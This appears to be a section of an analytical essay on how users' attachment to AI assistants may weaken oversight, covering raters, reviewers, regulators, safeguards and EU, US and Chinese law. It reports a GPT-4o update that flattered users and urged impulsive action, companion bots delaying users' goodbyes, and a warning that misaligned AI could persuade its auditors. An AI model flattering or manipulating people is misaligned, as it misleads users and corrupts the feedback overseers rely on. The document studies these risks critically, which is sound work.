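A user has to judge whether a particular answer is right. Attachment could affect whether they check it and how they interpret what they find. But the feedback experiments showed that people often fail to notice an assistant's bad record even when they have only just started using it. There is good evidence that users are weak overseers, but little that attachment is the reason.

Companies also rely on users' error reports to find faults. The man can't report bad advice that he believes was good. If he found out the advice was bad, he might still hesitate to complain about an assistant he was fond of, but no one has tested this.

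### Raters

Raters judge which replies are better, and developers train models on those judgements. In one common method, the model writes replies, the developer scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. One signal might measure accuracy and another whether users liked the reply.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, fully released on 25 April 2025, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

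A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If users' ratings have weight w, the total score is

(1 − w) × main signal + w × users' ratings.

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

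Three increases of 0.2 in the weight would each look harmless alone. Training would still favour the honest reply after the first two, but it would favour flattery after the third.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The model did well on the company's standard tests, none of which tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later said this was the wrong call. By Sunday 27 April it could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

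This is good evidence that users' approval can mislead a developer, but it isn't evidence of affective capture, because people can give a thumbs-up to a pleasant reply without feeling any bond. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much the ratings contributed.

The expert testers are an exception, because they sensed a problem despite having spent a lot of time with the model. They also knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Having a standard to compare the model with may have protected their judgement better than keeping their distance would have.

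Ratings can also mislead when developers collect them too early. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people initially found the warmer models more engaging, but most of that lead disappeared. A developer who collected ratings only after the first conversation would have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold. People also found emotional conversations 2.6 points more engaging than policy conversations in the first session, but over the whole month there was no reliable difference in engagement, and people rated the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful.

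Asking long-term users instead would reduce the effect of novelty, but those users have also had time to become attached. A better remedy may be to ask how helpful the model was, since warmth didn't raise those ratings. But users can still rate an inaccurate answer as helpful if they don't notice the error.

### Reviewers

An appointed reviewer, such as a doctor who signs off a diagnosis or an official who approves a benefits decision, decides whether to accept, change or reject what a system produces. The best-documented risk is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output without checking it enough. This happened in the experiments described earlier, where wrong suggestions led radiologists and AI-trained physicians into errors.

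Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues had people monitor a simulated flight, alone or in pairs, with an automated aid. The pairs were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the aid failed to flag, and to follow the aid when other instruments contradicted it. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice but no less likely to miss unflagged problems.

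None of these experiments varied how attached the reviewers were to the system. The suggestions came without a warm manner or a shared history, so the experiments show that reviewers, like users, can fail without being attached. A reviewer who had worked with the same friendly assistant for a year might do worse, but that is speculation.

People may become less attached to an assistant at work than at home. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Overall, the topic affected reliance about three times as much as the model's warmth did. A reviewer who talks to an assistant about planning applications is more like the policy group. But the same reviewer may talk to the same assistant about a divorce in the evening, and the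 trial doesn't show whether trust would carry over.

Reviewers might also face deliberate pressure. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with misaligned objectives could use persuasion to influence the people who audit them.

### The public and regulators

The public and regulators decide which systems are acceptable and when a company must change or withdraw one. They don't need to know whether any single answer is right, and regulators can use test results and accident reports instead of their own conversations with the system. But attached users can influence these decisions through votes, complaints and public consultations.

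The protest over GPT-4o's withdrawal shows that such influence is possible, although a company gave way rather than a government. Relationships with AI may also change what people think AI is. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues' participants saw the warmer models relatively more as a friend than as a tool, and their beliefs about AI consciousness in general had shifted. People who regard a system as a friend may be less willing to let a regulator restrict it.

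The influence of a small attached group depends on how a government gathers opinions. Suppose 10% of adults are attached to an AI, and only 20% of them support a proposed restriction, compared with 55% of everyone else. In a referendum with equal turnout, the restriction would pass with 51.5%. If the attached group were ten times as likely as other adults to answer a public consultation, they would submit just over half of the responses, and about 37% of all responses would support the restriction. A regulator that counted responses would wrongly conclude that most people opposed it.

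### Does a safeguard inherit the capture?

Suppose some people's attachment does amount to affective capture, so that evidence of error no longer lowers their trust. They would discount a warning, since it is just more evidence of error. A "check this answer" button would help only if they chose to press it, and a satisfaction survey would record their fondness as approval. Their attachment would compromise any safeguard that relies on their judgement, so better information would protect them less than other users, even though they need it most.

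The argument is valid, but it depends on how strong the capture is. If a warning lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 20 points among unattached users and 10 points among attached ones, it would still be worth having. People can also decide before their feelings are involved. The man could resolve in January to always ask the pharmacist about medicines, although he would still have to keep to this on the night he felt dizzy.

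Institutions have always relied on people with loyalties and affections. They often manage partiality by having somebody else make or check the decision, without trying to remove the feeling. A judge whose brother is on trial steps aside (recusal), but nobody expects the judge to stop loving him. In the US, the partner leading a listed company's audit must hand over to someone else after five years. A patient who likes her surgeon can ask another one for a second opinion.

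Such arrangements worked well in a field experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed these rules for a random group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements and, in the second year, paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

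The auditors were partial because of money, which may be easier to redirect than affection. The experiment also changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of random assignment. Still, repeating the auditors' measurements closely parallels checking an AI's answers, because it would expose a false report whatever the auditor's motive.

A second opinion helps only if the second person makes different mistakes from the first. If each reviewer misses a share p of errors, and their misses have a correlation of r, then both miss

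p² + r × p(1 − p).

With p = 0.3, two independent reviewers would both miss 9% of errors. If r is 0.5, they would both miss 19.5%, and if r is 1, they would both miss 30%, the same as one reviewer alone. The pairs in the flight simulator saw the same aid, which probably made their mistakes similar. Two reviewers who have spent a year with the same assistant could have the same problem. A better second reviewer would be someone who has never used the assistant and who gives their own answer before seeing the assistant's.

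Recusal and rotation are also harder to arrange for AI than for courts or audits. A judge can easily hand a case to a colleague who has never met the defendant, but an agency may struggle to find reviewers who don't use one of the few leading chatbots. With rotation, each new reviewer must also learn how the system tends to fail. Both arrangements need an organisation to run them. The man at home doesn't have one, so he has to decide for himself to ask the pharmacist for a second opinion.

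### Labels, reminders and warnings

One way to assess a safeguard is to ask whether its effectiveness depends on the user's feelings about the AI, as it does for AI labels, reminders and warnings.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested whether labeling a message as AI-written changes how persuasive it is. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy and told some that an AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 points on average. About 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's opinions moved or how accurate they thought the message was.

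Labels reduced liking in some of the earlier experiments, so a label may weaken the bond somewhat without making the argument less persuasive. However, the policy messages were single pieces of text, and a label might have a different effect in a long conversation. A label would have little effect on the man with the tablets, because he has known for a year that his assistant is a machine.

Periodic reminders repeat the label, usually after some hours of continuous use. This timing suits a teenager who talks to a character all night better than someone who becomes attached through a year of short chats. If the timer restarted with each conversation, participants in Fang and colleagues' trial would rarely have seen a reminder, because they typically used the chatbot for only a few minutes a day.

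Reminding users that a companion isn't human might also do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that repeated reminders could distress people who are already isolated. This is plausible, since many of the users in Chen and Hiniker's interviews knew the facts and still felt the bond. A reminder would give them no new information and might interrupt them at a vulnerable moment. But some users come to believe that their companion is conscious or human-like, and for them the reminder isn't redundant. To settle the question, researchers would have to assign reminders at random and measure distress as well as use.

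A warning about a specific answer is more promising because it gives users information they don't already have. In the man's case, "this answer about stopping medication may be wrong" would be more useful than "you are talking to an AI". The confidence cues in Qazi and colleagues' trial helped physicians, although they still had to act on them. The physicians had no bond with the system, so it isn't clear how well such a warning would work for someone who did.

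### Safeguards that avoid the user's feelings

Independent tests are the simplest alternative. A tester can ask a model a thousand questions about medicines and have pharmacists mark the answers. If 80 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 8%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, and nobody's affection for the assistant affects that figure. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a release, even when users liked the model in trials. These changes would make release decisions depend less on users' approval, but the company would still be judging its own product.

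The GPT-4o case also shows that having plenty of tests isn't enough, because none of OpenAI's tests checked for the fault that mattered. A test of single questions about medicines would also miss an assistant that answers correctly on the first day but gives way after weeks of hints. Testers therefore need long conversations with users who are sad, insistent or wrong.

Outcome checks measure what happened after people took the advice. For example, a health service could compare how often users and non-users of an assistant stop taking their tablets early. These checks can reveal faults that no tester thought of, but they are slow. They also work only where someone records the outcome, so they would be little help with advice on whether to leave a marriage.

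Reviewers who have no history with the assistant can also read transcripts, which leave out its voice and face. Some warmth would remain in the words, so it may help to reduce each conversation to a list of the factual claims the assistant made. A reviewer would then see "a short break from these tablets is safe" without the sympathy that came before it, but would still need to look up the drug to judge that claim. Reading private conversations also intrudes on users' privacy, though a model could rate them instead, as in Sharma and colleagues' study.

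Finally, developers can limit relationship-seeking design, for example by stopping a system from claiming feelings or asking users not to leave. Kirk and colleagues measured how relationship-seeking a model is on a ten-point scale, so a regulator could in principle set a maximum. Users would probably lose little, since using a warmer model for a month didn't measurably improve health. But oversight might not improve much either, because people could still talk to the system about their problems, and doing so affected reliance more than warmth did.

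### What the law requires

The main rules in the European Union, China and two US states include both kinds of safeguard. The table shows when each applies and who has to judge well for it to work.

| Rule | Applies from | Main requirement | Who has to judge well |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | No harmful manipulation | Regulators and courts |
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Regular notices that the companion isn't human | Users |
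| California's companion law | 1 January 2026 | AI notices, with reminders for minors | Users |
| China's Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | No design aimed at dependence; reminders; safety assessments | Providers, regulators and users |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Notice that people are dealing with AI | Users |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Appointed reviewers |

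The EU dates come from the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the combined text.

Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A kind voice would rarely meet all of these conditions. A companion that begs a user to stay comes closer to using a manipulative technique, but delaying a goodbye slightly would hardly count as significant harm. The Article also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation".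 It doesn't mention loneliness, so a lonely user would have to argue that loneliness is a social situation.

Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Providers must do this by the first interaction at the latest, but the Article doesn't require them to repeat it. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) states that the aim is to help people recognise AI and so reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. The notice addresses deception about what the system is, which was never the man's problem. The duty already applies, but the guidelines take effect only once the Commission formally adopts them in every EU language, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

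Article 14 explicitly addresses automation bias. Providers of high-risk systems must enable human overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification is a better design than the shared screen in the flight simulator. The duty to stay aware of over-reliance is a weaker safeguard because it depends on the same judgement that over-reliance affects.

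The earlier date applies to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and the later one applies to AI in products already subject to EU safety law. A private system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An ordinary chatbot used at home would not normally count as high-risk, and the Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Article 14 therefore protects people from an official who trusts AI too readily, but it does not help the man with the tablets.

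The two US laws, both passed in 2025, rely more heavily on notices. New York requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California requires a notice when a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human. If an operator in California knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Both states also require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. This safeguard doesn't depend on users' judgement about the AI.

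China's rules go furthest in regulating the design of AI companions. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, and exclude those that don't, such as work assistants and question-answering tools. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text (2026) shows that providers may not aim to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. They must let users leave promptly and may not delay them by continuing the conversation, which seems to rule out the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

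Other parts of the Chinese rules depend on the user. Providers must remind all users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must also show a prominent message that the content comes from AI. The user doesn't have to recognise the dependence, but the remedy is a label aimed at someone who is already attached.

The law professor Chen Liang expects the rules to encourage companies to move away from maximising engagement (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). The penalties alone may be too small to do that. Latham & Watkins puts the highest fine at about US$30,000, for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm, though regulators can also order a company to stop the service.

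Providers in China must assess their services before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones, and send the results to the provincial internet regulator. The assessment must cover how the service handles users in crisis, how long people use it, and how the provider deals with complaints. It doesn't specifically have to cover how often the companion's advice is right. The EU requires providers to declare accuracy only for high-risk systems. A companion that gives bad advice about blood pressure tablets could therefore meet the specific requirements on notices, reminders and exits in all four places without anyone having measured its error rate.
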